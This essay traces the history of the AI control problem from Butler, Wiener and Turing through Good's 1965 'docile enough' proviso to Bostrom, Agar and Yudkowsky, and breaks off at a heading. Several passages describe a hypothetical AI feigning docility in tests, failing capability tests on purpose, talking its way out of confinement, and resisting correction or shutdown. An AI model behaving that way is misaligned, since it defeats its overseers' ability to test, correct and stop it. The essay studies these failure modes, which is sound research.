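By 1965, people had been writing for about a century about machines that escape human control. Samuel Butler, Jack Williamson, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had each described a way this could happen, some more specifically than Good. But in the works where they raised the danger, none of the four proposed asking the machine how to control it.

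### Servants that take charge

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press in June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He expected machines to gain "the real supremacy over the world" as more and more people spent their lives tending them, rather than through a revolt. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than before.

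In Butler's account, people become the docile ones. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they needed people to feed, repair and build them. He saw that this need might not last, since machines already helped to make other machines. Good's ultraintelligent machine would need people even less, because it would design its own successors, although it might still need people to build them. Butler's only remedy was to destroy every machine immediately, and he argued that if this was impossible, people were already slaves.

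Butler was joking at least some of the time (he imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but he describes how people could lose control of machines that never disobey. Good's proviso does not rule this out, because a machine could be docile enough to tell people exactly how to switch it off, and they might still depend on it too much to do so.

In Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), the machines take charge much faster. The main character, Underhill, sells ordinary androids, which do little beyond what people tell them. When his own android starts clearing away an uneaten dinner, he has to order it, slowly and in the right rhythm, to stop and set the table again. The new humanoids don't need such instructions. When one asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its services, he says he would rather run his own business and take care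 of himself. It politely replies that this is impossible because of its Prime Directive to serve, obey and guard people.

The directive includes obedience, but the humanoids overrule Underhill because they put guarding him first. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics also put protecting people above obeying them. A robot must obey people unless this would conflict with the first law, which forbids it to injure anyone or to let anyone come to harm through inaction. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, finds the same basic points in both sets of rules. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so a machine that applied the rule about inaction strictly enough could find a reason to refuse almost any order. One humanoid tells Underhill that driving is too dangerous for human beings.

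The humanoids are also open about how they work. One tells Underhill that they are all limbs of a single brain on a planet called Wing IV, which is what someone who wanted to stop them would need to know. But Wing IV is 109 light years away, so their openness gives him no control over them. Their operations on people who resist remove even the memory of having rebelled, so asking people afterward whether they are happy with the machines would reveal nothing.

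### Knowing when to switch it off

Turing gave the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He thought many people disliked the idea of a thinking machine because it might think better than they did. Even if people could keep such machines "in a subservient position", he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought it would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

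Turing therefore had a method of control, which Good's clause lacks. People already have the means to use it, and it doesn't require the machine's cooperation. But Turing mentioned it in passing, in a remark about humiliation, and did not claim that it would work. He probably had little faith in it. In another radio presentation, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which lukeprog quotes, he said that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage".

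Turing did not explain how people would recognise a "strategic moment". Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might not know when to turn off a fast machine until it was too late. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. People with a working switch could be just as helpless if they did not know what the machine was doing.

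Wiener's other example was a driver who hits a wall before he can react. If, to use invented numbers, he is travelling at 30 metres a second and takes 1.5 seconds to react, he will cover 45 metres before touching the brake. Better brakes will not save him if the wall is 40 metres away when he first sees it. Similarly, a switch is useful only if people can notice a problem, understand it and act before the damage is done.

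This danger does not depend on ultraintelligence. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time. His main evidence was a checkers program that could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that such machines had definitely escaped their makers' completely effective control. That is true in one sense, since the programmer could no longer foresee or match the program's moves. But losing control of a game is much less serious than losing control of a machine, and the programmer could still turn the program off whenever he liked.

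The docile machine in Good's clause could supply the information that Wiener's operators lack, perhaps by warning them that they ought to stop it. But they would have to understand the warning in time to act on it, and Wiener thought that people might not understand how a machine had performed a task until long after it had finished.

### Getting what one asked for

Turing also pointed out that obedience does not make a machine predictable. He agreed that a computer can only do what people order it to do, unless it has a mechanical fault. But people need not know the consequences of their orders, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. Turing was arguing that machines could be original, and he thought people should be pleased when one surprised them, as a teacher is pleased with a pupil.

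Wiener was more worried about such surprises. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money when his son dies in a factory accident. He thought machines could follow instructions just as literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points and sacrifice the nation if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

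Good's clause contains nothing like this. The bottle factory never disobeys or hides how to stop it, but its owner doesn't know that he should stop it. More docility would not help him, at least if "docile" means "submissive". A less submissive human manager might have questioned whether anyone would buy so many bottles.

Good's proviso might cover badly chosen purposes if telling people everything about keeping the machine under control included warning them about such purposes. But this interpretation reads a lot into the words "tell us how". It also assumes that the machine knows what people really want and cares whether they get it, which is the difficulty Wiener was describing.

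### Can a machine be both intelligent and docile?

Wiener also raised a problem for docility. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel. Slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that the slave must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. He thought the dominance by machines that Butler had predicted would come nearer as machines became more capable.

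Good's machine had to be docile and also far surpass everyone intellectually, and these qualities conflict if Wiener was right. But his comparison with a Greek slave proves less than Wiener suggests, because builders may be able to choose what a machine wants, whereas the slave wanted his freedom and no one had designed him to want anything else. Wiener also objects to complete subservience, while Good asked only for a machine that was docile "enough".

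The philosopher would have dominated his master by advising him, since he could hardly have used force, and the master would have gone on believing that he himself was in charge. This makes the philosopher a more awkward example for Good, whose proviso relies on the machine's advice. The proviso is exposed to the same danger even if intelligence and obedience can go together.

### The clause and the modern problem

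The table compares Good's 1965 paper with six parts of the control and alignment problems. "States" means that Good asserts the point, "implies" means that it follows fairly directly from what he wrote, though he did not spell it out, and "omits" means that a reader would have to supply it. The last column gives the closest match in the earlier writings.

| Part of the problem | Good in 1965 | Reason | Closest earlier match |
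|---|---|---|---|
| Capability does not guarantee control | States | He makes docility a further condition on a machine that already surpasses people | Butler and Wiener both say that people may lose control as machines improve |
| People may specify the wrong aims | Omits | He discusses teaching by reward, but not rewards for the wrong thing | Wiener states it |
| A machine may resist correction | Implies | He requires docility, so a machine might lack it, and he mentions a fictional machine that refuses to design a better one | Williamson's humanoids overrule people who object |
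| A machine may feign good behaviour | Omits | He gives no way to tell a docile machine from one that is pretending | Wiener's philosopher, who only seems to serve |
| Successors must stay safe | Implies | He expects machines to design all later machines, on principles he declines to guess | Butler discusses machines that make machines, but not how to keep them safe |
| People must be able to check the machine's advice | Omits | He wants the machine to tell people a method, but does not ask how they would test it | Wiener says that understanding may come too late, though he is not discussing advice |

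Some of these verdicts are debatable. The verdict on successors is generous, because Good never connected the proviso with his remark about later machines, and a stricter reader would count that as an omission.

The verdict on feigned behaviour holds even though Good's proviso correctly excludes a machine that only pretends to be docile. People need to know whether an actual machine meets the proviso before they can decide whether to trust it, and the proviso doesn't help them find out.

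In all three cases that Good omits, people might see nothing wrong. The bottle factory is running well, the pretender is behaving well, and the bad advice sounds sensible. The resistance he had in mind was easier to spot, because the machine in the science fiction story openly refuses to do what people ask.

The table covers only the 1965 paper. Good's views as a whole would score better, because in 1959 he recommended giving machines the right aim, and in 1970 he explained how a machine might prevent people from switching it off.

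### The case for anticipation

Good's best claim to having anticipated these problems is that he made the machine's benefit depend on control. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, though he left this condition out of his conclusions. Intelligence alone would not meet the condition, and someone who thought a clever enough machine was bound to be safe would have had no reason to add it.

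Good also treats control as unsolved in this clause, since people do not normally need a machine to tell them how to do what they already know how to do. Turing's remark about the power supply suggests that they might already have a method, but Good apparently did not think they could rely on one. On the weak reading of the proviso, people might still find a method themselves, but Good does not suggest that anyone had.

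Good was also right to connect control with the machine's disposition. A builder following the proviso would have to consider whether the machine was willing to help, as well as locks and switches. Williamson had already shown in fiction that a machine's disposition could matter more than its orders, but Good made the point in a technical paper and applied it to the first ultraintelligent machine. Good's argument suggests that people may have to get that machine right because it could soon be designing others, whereas in Butler's letter they have ages to notice what is happening.

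### The case against

However, the proviso is one subordinate clause in a long paper. Good did not explain how control could fail, give an example of a machine that is not docile enough, or propose any research on the subject, though he suggested new research throughout the paper, mostly on memory, language and information retrieval. He did not apologise for speculating, because he thought speculation should make up a larger share of the work in the early stages of any endeavour. That is a fair defence of the brain theory, which, unlike the proviso, he developed at length and hoped experiments would test.

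The word "docile" may also assume much of the solution. People who have an ultraintelligent machine that honestly answers questions about how to control it have already solved a large part of the problem. The machine need only be docile "enough", but people would have to make it that docile without the machine's help.

A timeline by lukeprog of new ideas about the dangers of AI has entries for Good's remarks of 1959, 1970 and 1982, but mentions the 1965 paper only as the source of the term "intelligence explosion" and as further reading. This omission is weak evidence that the proviso added nothing, because lukeprog calls the timeline incomplete and it has no entry for Wiener's article either. Burden and colleagues (2023) describe the alignment problem as a refinement of older concerns, including Butler's, adapted to modern technology. By that standard Good's clause belongs to the history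 of the alignment problem, but so does *Frankenstein*, which they also mention. They add that most thought about alignment or human-level AI before 2000 was extremely speculative.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called the early warnings "rather vague". This describes the proviso fairly, since it doesn't say what an uncontrolled machine would do or why. It is less fair to Wiener, who described how a machine could follow its instructions and still ruin its owner, and explained why the owner might not stop it in time.

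It is unclear whether Good had any of these earlier writings in mind. His reference list includes other work on machines and brains, such as W. R. Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, but nothing by Butler, Turing or Wiener. He listed only works he mentioned in the text, so he may still have known all three, though if he knew Wiener's article, he left out its most useful idea.

Good therefore has a better claim to have anticipated the control problem than the alignment problem. He saw that people might build a machine far more intelligent than themselves without knowing how to control it, and he made its value to them depend on their finding out how. The 1965 paper contains almost nothing about whether the machine would pursue the right purpose, a problem Wiener has a much stronger claim to have anticipated. But Wiener told people to get the purpose right before they started the machine and did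 not suggest that it could help them, as Good did in the same words that make his proviso look naive.

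## Who quotes the proviso, and who leaves it out?

In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the blogger jefftk (2026) notes that before he read Good's paper in November 2026, he had only seen people cite it for one paragraph. The first two of that paragraph's five sentences set out the intelligence explosion, the third makes the last-invention claim and adds the proviso, and the last two are about science fiction. A writer who ends the quotation at "need ever make" cuts the third sentence short and makes its conditional claim unconditional.

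### Quoting Good on growth

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers ends his quotation from Good at "need ever make", with a full stop and no ellipsis. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In its simplest form, his argument is that there will be AI+, that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, and therefore that there will be AI++. He uses Good's reasoning to support the second premise.

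This argument does not mention control or benefits, so it needs neither the proviso nor the last-invention claim. Chalmers could have ended the quotation one sentence earlier, at "left far behind", and kept everything he uses. He discusses the possible benefits and dangers separately, in his own words, and they range from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race.

Chalmers expects AI++ only in the absence of "defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, including disasters, disinclination and active prevention. If people could control the first ultraintelligent machine, they could order it not to design a successor, and that would be a defeater. The docility Good asked for could therefore help people prevent the explosion he thought would "unquestionably" follow.

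Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ends the quotation in the same place, also without an ellipsis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether a machine that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent would gain enough each time to keep improving.

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, stays above 1, and dies away if *k* stays below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have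 doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky wants to know which of these cases a self-improving machine would resemble, and he can ask that without the proviso.

Yudkowsky also points out that the bricks in Fermi's uranium pile did not push out the control rod, whereas a machine with the goal of improving itself might work around obstacles people put in its way, perhaps by stealing computing power. How fast it grew would depend partly on which obstacles it accepted, which is a matter of docility. The idea in Good's clause is therefore relevant even to a theory of growth, though Yudkowsky raises it without quoting the clause. In a footnote he adds that whether a powerful AI would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals.

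### Quoting Good on benefits

The proviso matters more when a writer promises benefits, because a machine that nobody controls may not provide them. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also ends its quotation at "need ever make", but it uses the passage only to define the intelligence explosion. When it discusses benefits, such as curing diseases, achieving world peace and ending food shortages, it adds its own condition, that people have programmed the machine "with the right motivations". With the wrong ones, the machine might exterminate people or, more likely, take the resources that keep them alive and use them for something else.

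MIRI's condition differs from Good's. MIRI's requires builders to give the machine the right motivations before it becomes powerful, whereas Good's machine could have somewhat faulty ones as long as it told people in time how to control it. MIRI also gives a reason to doubt that people could recognise a docile machine. A weak AI with bad motivations might do best by faking benevolence until it was strong, and in the meantime it would presumably seem docile.

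The computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer to using the shortened sentence as a promise. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides from 2014 or later, he leaves out the proviso and ends the last-invention claim with a full stop. Below it he lists things that success in AI might bring, including avoiding war and ecological catastrophe, achieving immortality and spreading through the universe.

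Russell's next slide quotes Good on the explosion and, after an ellipsis, Good's remark that people seldom make "this point" outside science fiction. The ellipsis replaces both the last-invention claim and the proviso. On the slide, "this point" can only mean the explosion, which is probably what Good meant, so the cut doesn't misrepresent him. Russell gives the warning in his own words on the following slide, where he writes that success would be the biggest event in human history and that "it's important that it not be the last".

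Leaving out the clause does more harm in an article about Russell in the British magazine Prospect. The writer quotes Good's claim without the condition, then adds that if films like the *Terminator* series are to be believed, the machine could be the last invention people ever *can* make. A reader would think the warning came from Hollywood and not from Good, who had put one in the same sentence as his claim. The writer then gives little weight to similar fears from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk because neither is an expert in AI. Good would have been harder to dismiss in this way, since the article introduces him as a computer scientist and a colleague of Turing.

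### Writers who keep the clause

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is the earliest of the texts compared here to quote the proviso. Vinge, a science fiction writer, prepared it for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He quotes the last-invention sentence in full, marks a gap, and adds the sentence from Good's Conclusions that repeats the claim without the condition. He does not comment on the difference.

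Nick Bostrom also includes the proviso in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In an extract on Bookmate, an e-book service, he calls the passage "oft-quoted" and says Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario.

Barrat had complained the year before that people often leave the clause out. He quotes the passage in its shortened form, ending in an ellipsis, then restores and emphasises the second half of the sentence. He thinks writers almost always omit the paper's opening sentence too, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. In his view, the two sentences together show that Good believed people needed superintelligent machines to save them from problems such as the nuclear arms race, but also knew that the machines "could blow up in our faces".

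Barrat is right to want both sentences. The opening is a reason to hurry and the proviso is a reason to be careful, so a writer who restored only the proviso would make Good look more cautious than he was. But Barrat also reads the proviso in the strong sense, to mean that only the machine can work out how to control it. Good saw a danger, but he does not say in the proviso that people could never find a method of their own.

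Russell made a similar complaint in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he restored the words missing from his slides. He calls the paragraph a staple of discussions of superintelligent AI, "although the caveats at the end are usually left out". He takes the passage as evidence that Good, like Butler, Turing and Wiener, worried about losing control. He also writes that Good starts by treating AI as a possible saviour and becomes more cautious as the paper goes on. That describes the first few pages well, but not the Conclusions, where Good leaves out the caveat.

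Russell then explains that people often cite the intelligence explosion as the main source of risk because it would leave so little time to solve the control problem. If he is right, the proviso needs a time limit. A machine that was willing to explain how to control it would be docile enough for Good's wording, but its explanation would be useless if it came after the machine's successors had taken over.

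Among recent writers, jefftk keeps the proviso and both sentences about science fiction. He thinks the passage is becoming more relevant as AI automates AI research, and cites an AI Futures Project forecast of an intelligence explosion starting in 2027. He writes that making our last invention "relinquishes our influence over the future". Good's sentence does not imply this, since people who kept the machine under control would still have influence. jefftk's conclusion follows if nobody meets the condition, and he thinks disastrous mistakes are likely at the present pace. Other recent writers cite Good among the early warnings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Good's paper directly before Wiener's 1960 article in its references.

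### The quotations compared

| Author | Year | Proviso included? | Purpose of the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Yes, followed by Good's later version without it | To show that some people in the 1960s foresaw the effects of superhuman intelligence |
| Chalmers | 2010 | No | To support the step from AI+ to AI++ |
| MIRI | 2011 or later | No | To define the intelligence explosion |
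| Barrat | 2013 | Yes, after a shortened version | To show that Good saw the danger |
| Yudkowsky | 2013 | No | To introduce the question of how fast a machine could improve itself |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Yes | To credit Good with an early statement of the scenario |
| Russell (slides) | 2014 or later | No | To introduce the possible benefits of AI, then the explosion |
| Prospect | 2014 or later | No | To introduce hopes and fears about AI |
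| Russell (*Human Compatible*) | 2019 | Yes | To introduce the explosion and Good's worry about control |
| jefftk | 2026 | Yes | To connect Good's argument with the automation of AI research |

Five of these ten texts include the clause and five leave it out. Two of the five that include it do so while complaining that others drop it. These counts do not settle whether Barrat and Russell are right about what writers usually do, because ten texts chosen because they are interesting are not a fair sample.

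Leaving the proviso out of a quotation is poor evidence of what a writer thinks about control. Russell omitted it from his slides but included it in his book, and he warned of the danger in both. A missing ellipsis also proves little. Most of these writers drop Good's reference to his earlier work, which comes just after the words "left far behind", without marking the gap. They include Vinge, Barrat and Bostrom, who all keep the proviso. Some may have copied a version that someone else had already shortened.

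### Vinge's objection

Vinge quoted the proviso but did not think it would protect people. He wrote that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The charge is fair to the 1965 paper, though Good pursued some of those consequences in 1970, when he described a machine that gets rid of the people who might switch it off. The comparison with animals is weaker and, like Wiener's comparison with a Greek slave, proves less than it seems to, since rabbits had no influence over what people would want.

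The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed controlling superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution". To argue against confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over some years of the prisoners' time, they could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Ten years for the prisoners would be about five minutes for the masters.

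This is awkward for a proviso that relies on the machine's advice. But the prisoner in the example wants to get out, and a docile machine might not. The argument shows that confinement is a bad substitute for docility, but not that docility is impossible.

In his argument about rules, Vinge allowed that a safe machine might be possible. He called a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities a wonderful dream. But he objected that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines. Good's wording doesn't address this, because it covers only whether one machine is docile. That might be enough if the first ultraintelligent machine stayed so far ahead that no rival mattered. If a competitor could build a less docile one a few months later, people would need to control that one too.

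Vinge also recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He found it wonderful but paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it, because the stronger party's gain is hard to explain in terms of game theory. Unlike the proviso, the rule could protect people who had already lost control of the machine, but only if the machine followed it.

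## How did Bostrom recast docility as a control problem?

Good asked for a docile machine without explaining where its docility would come from, and Nick Bostrom made that question central. In 2003 he argued that the outcome depends on the motives designers give the machine at the start. By 2014 he thought that giving it the right motives looked very difficult, and that people could not rely on tests to check whether they had succeeded.

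### Choosing the machine's motives

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make. He does not mention Good or the proviso, but he sets his own condition that designers should make friendliness the machine's top goal.

Wiener had thought that nothing could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could be docile, but that its intelligence would not make it so. He agrees that people rarely make willing slaves, but sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that has serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to free itself. It could equally have the sole goal of making paperclips and resist any attempt to change that goal.

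He also argues that a friendly machine would stay friendly. Suppose its top goal is X and it considers changing that goal to Y. It would judge the change by its current goal, and because a machine with goal Y would probably do less to bring about X, it would keep X. If he is right, a friendly machine would also have a reason to design friendly successors, which helps with Good's long series of machines. But a machine with a bad goal would keep it for the same reason. Bostrom also limits the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, which Good's neural network, taught by reward and punishment, might not have.

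In 2003 Bostrom still thought it best to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both it and superintelligence. Good had given no argument of this kind for his opening claim about human survival.

### Control before the machine

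In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) quotes Good's passage with the proviso, then turns to the pioneers of AI without discussing docility. He writes that they expected machines to match people soon but mostly did not consider that machines would then surpass people. He jokes that imagining machines as capable as people had exhausted their "speculation muscle". He adds that "for the most part" they gave no thought to safety either. Good is his exception on machines surpassing people, and "for the most part" allows for Turing and Wiener as exceptions on safety.

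The book begins with a fable. Some sparrows want an owl to help build their nests, and one hopes it could also advise them. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle suggests learning how to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find taming very hard to work out without an owl to practise on. Good's proviso suggests that the sparrows could instead raise the owl and ask it how to tame owls, but they would then depend on the answer of an owl that nobody had tamed.

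Bostrom sides with Scronkfinkle. He thinks people will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. They therefore need a working method of control before the machine becomes superintelligent. This is a serious problem for the strong reading of the proviso, on which only the machine can find the method, because people would need the method before Good's machine was clever enough to explain it.

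Bostrom had also become more doubtful about leaving questions of meaning to the machine. In 2003 he suggested that it could help people work out what they really intended by a request. In the book, he imagines a machine that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant, so it uses that understanding only to avoid being stopped.

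### Limiting what it can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom divides methods of control into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do. The table lists the four methods in each class, with the closest idea in Good's writings.

| Class | Method | How it works | Closest idea in Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Boxing | Restricts the system's contact with the world | None: he wanted it to have artificial limbs |
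| Capability | Incentives | Makes cooperation pay | Teaching by reward and punishment (1965) |
| Capability | Stunting | Limits its hardware or information | None |
| Capability | Tripwires | Shut it down at signs of danger | Keeping an eye on its motives (1970) |
| Motivation | Direct specification | States the rules or goals it should follow | The aim of serving human beings (1959) |
| Motivation | Domesticity | Gives it modest goals | The docile adviser (1965) |
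| Motivation | Indirect normativity | Gives it a procedure for finding the right values | Inferring ethics from existing literature (1982) |
| Motivation | Augmentation | Makes a mind with acceptable motives more intelligent | None |

Capability control tends to work best on systems that are of little use. A boxed machine might have no internet connection and sit inside a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, but it has to communicate with someone to be useful, and like Vinge's prisoners it may talk its way out. A machine with too little memory or speed to be dangerous may be just ordinary software. A tripwire works only if people leave the system off after it shuts down, and impatient programmers might switch it back on.

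Incentives could in principle make even a hostile machine give good advice. Bostrom imagines one that values secret strings of numbers, which its makers hand over one at a time. The first string gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. The next string is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones together. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the machine does better to cooperate. But the machine has to trust its makers to hand over the strings, and the makers have to be able to tell good answers from bad, as the teacher of Good's machine does.

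### The adviser as an oracle

Good's docile adviser resembles what Bostrom calls an oracle, a system that only answers questions, because it would tell people how to control it. The match is not exact. Good also expected his machine to design better machines, which is closer to what Bostrom calls a "genie," a system that carries out commands.

Bostrom sees advantages in an oracle. Its makers would want it to answer truthfully, without manipulating anyone, and otherwise to have little effect on the world. That is simpler to specify than a complete set of human values. An oracle is also easier to box, since it needs only a text channel.

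A machine whose only goal was to answer correctly could still be dangerous. It might try to make people ask it easier questions. It might also seek vast resources to make sure its answers were right, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) points out. Bostrom's remedy is to have the machine answer a single question with a fixed amount of computation and then shut down. Its makers might also give it the goal of having little effect on the world, but they would need to be sure the machine measured "little" as they did.

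The oracle's answers may also do harm. Someone might ask for a plan and get one that fits the wording of the request but not its purpose. Carrying it out would be as bad as if the machine had acted itself. Even an oracle that works perfectly would give enormous power to whoever operates it, so it matters whom Good meant by "us". Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, observes that most of the intuitively appealing safety approaches Bostrom examines turn out to be "surprisingly dangerous".

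Bostrom comes closest to the proviso when he considers how people could use an oracle they do not trust. It could still help with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. People could also show it a design for a supposedly safe AI and ask it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or less. They should ask few such questions, because every answer gives the oracle an opportunity to manipulate them. They could also ask several oracles that cannot communicate the same question, and look at the answer only if all of them agree. There are many ways to lie, so oracles that could not coordinate would be most likely to agree on the truth.

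This removes the need for docility only where people can check the answer. Bostrom notes that a deceptive oracle could answer correctly when it expected people to be able to verify the answer, and falsely otherwise.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom thinks builders cannot find out whether a sufficiently intelligent machine is docile by watching it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. A machine with bad aims will behave as well as one with good aims if it understands that misbehaving would keep it locked up. It may even fail some tests of ability on purpose, so that its progress alarms nobody. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn," the machine cooperates while it is weak, then turns on people without warning once it is too strong for them to stop.

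Experience with weaker systems could make people overconfident. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless cars have fewer accidents, and military robots kill fewer bystanders, as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter machines are safer. They have good evidence for this, but all of it comes from machines too weak to plan a deception.

The turn can begin without deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being good company and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has nothing to hide, and an honest answer about its goal would sound docile. Good's proviso is vulnerable to this case even if the machine never lies, because the machine might give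 sincere advice on how to control it but leave out a danger it has not yet thought of.

Bayes' theorem, which Good used in his account of recall, shows how little good behaviour may prove. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Bostrom. Suppose builders think there is a 0.5 chance that their machine is docile. A docile machine is certain to behave well in a test, and one that is not docile has a 0.95 chance of doing so, because it usually manages to pretend. If the machine behaves well, the chance that it is docile becomes

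(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5 / 0.975 ≈ 0.513.

The test has raised the builders' confidence from 50% to about 51%. If a machine that was not docile had a 0.1 chance of passing, the same result would have raised it to about 91%. The test is therefore less useful the better such machines are at pretending to be docile.

More tests might not help much. If the tests were independent, 20 passes would raise the chance of docility to about 0.74, but a machine that passed the first by recognising it as a test would probably recognise the others. A single failure, by contrast, would prove that the machine is not docile, because in this example a docile machine never fails.

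A machine can pretend in this way only if it has aims that reach beyond the test, knows that people are watching and can hide those aims. There may be a period when it has the aims but cannot yet hide them, and people could catch it then. Bostrom suggests a tripwire that scans a machine's thinking for the moment it first intends to deceive, though he warns that some neural networks may be too opaque for this.

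### Agar's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that this early period will be long enough. He admits that nobody has solved the control problem, but argues that people can reasonably expect to solve it. He compares it to extending the range of electric cars. In early 2016 engineers did not know how to build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres on one charge, but they knew roughly where the solution would come from. By contrast, no existing line of research leads to bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar expects the solution to the control problem to come from progress in AI.

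Agar's main reason is that the ability to act in the world develops gradually. IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines with plans of their own to be similarly clumsy. If one formed a harmful goal, he thinks people would notice and correct it as parents correct a child, and unlike parents, they could rewrite its program. He also expects machines to keep one another in check.

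Agar rightly objects that even if nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to wipe people out, it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one. But he goes too far in saying that Bostrom's thought experiments give no support to the claim that someone is likely to. The electrode example shows how a goal that sounds harmless could lead to disaster, so builders might produce a dangerous machine without anything going visibly wrong.

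The comparison with batteries is also weaker than it looks. An engineer can measure a car's range by driving it until it stops, but nobody can measure docility so directly if a machine that lacks it can pass the same tests. Correcting clumsy machines could even make docility harder to measure, because it removes the bad behaviour that people notice and may leave the rest. Agar's programmers look for "offending lines of code", but the strongest AI systems are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training.

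The number of attempts people get depends on how quickly machines improve, and Agar has some support on this point. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills and there is no single place to improve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might meet a "wall" of growing complexity. Either would allow more time for corrections, which helps only if the faults stay visible.

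Agar accepts that some risk of extinction would remain, and compares it to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which is worth taking for the benefits. A jogger risks only his own life, but Bostrom notes that a project to build superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

### Bostrom in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's recent work is more about who should build advanced AI, and when. In 2025 he proposed that companies develop it within a framework set by governments, with shares open to investors worldwide. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since people now alive will die without a great advance in medicine. Considering only their interests, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best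 course is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly to study the system before full deployment.

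## Why did Yudkowsky think docility would not come by default?

Yudkowsky took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, but he doubted that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile unless its builders first solved a hard design problem. At first he wanted them to give the machine the right goals, an approach he called "Friendly AI". Later he also worked on corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it even when its goals are wrong.

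### The right goals from the start

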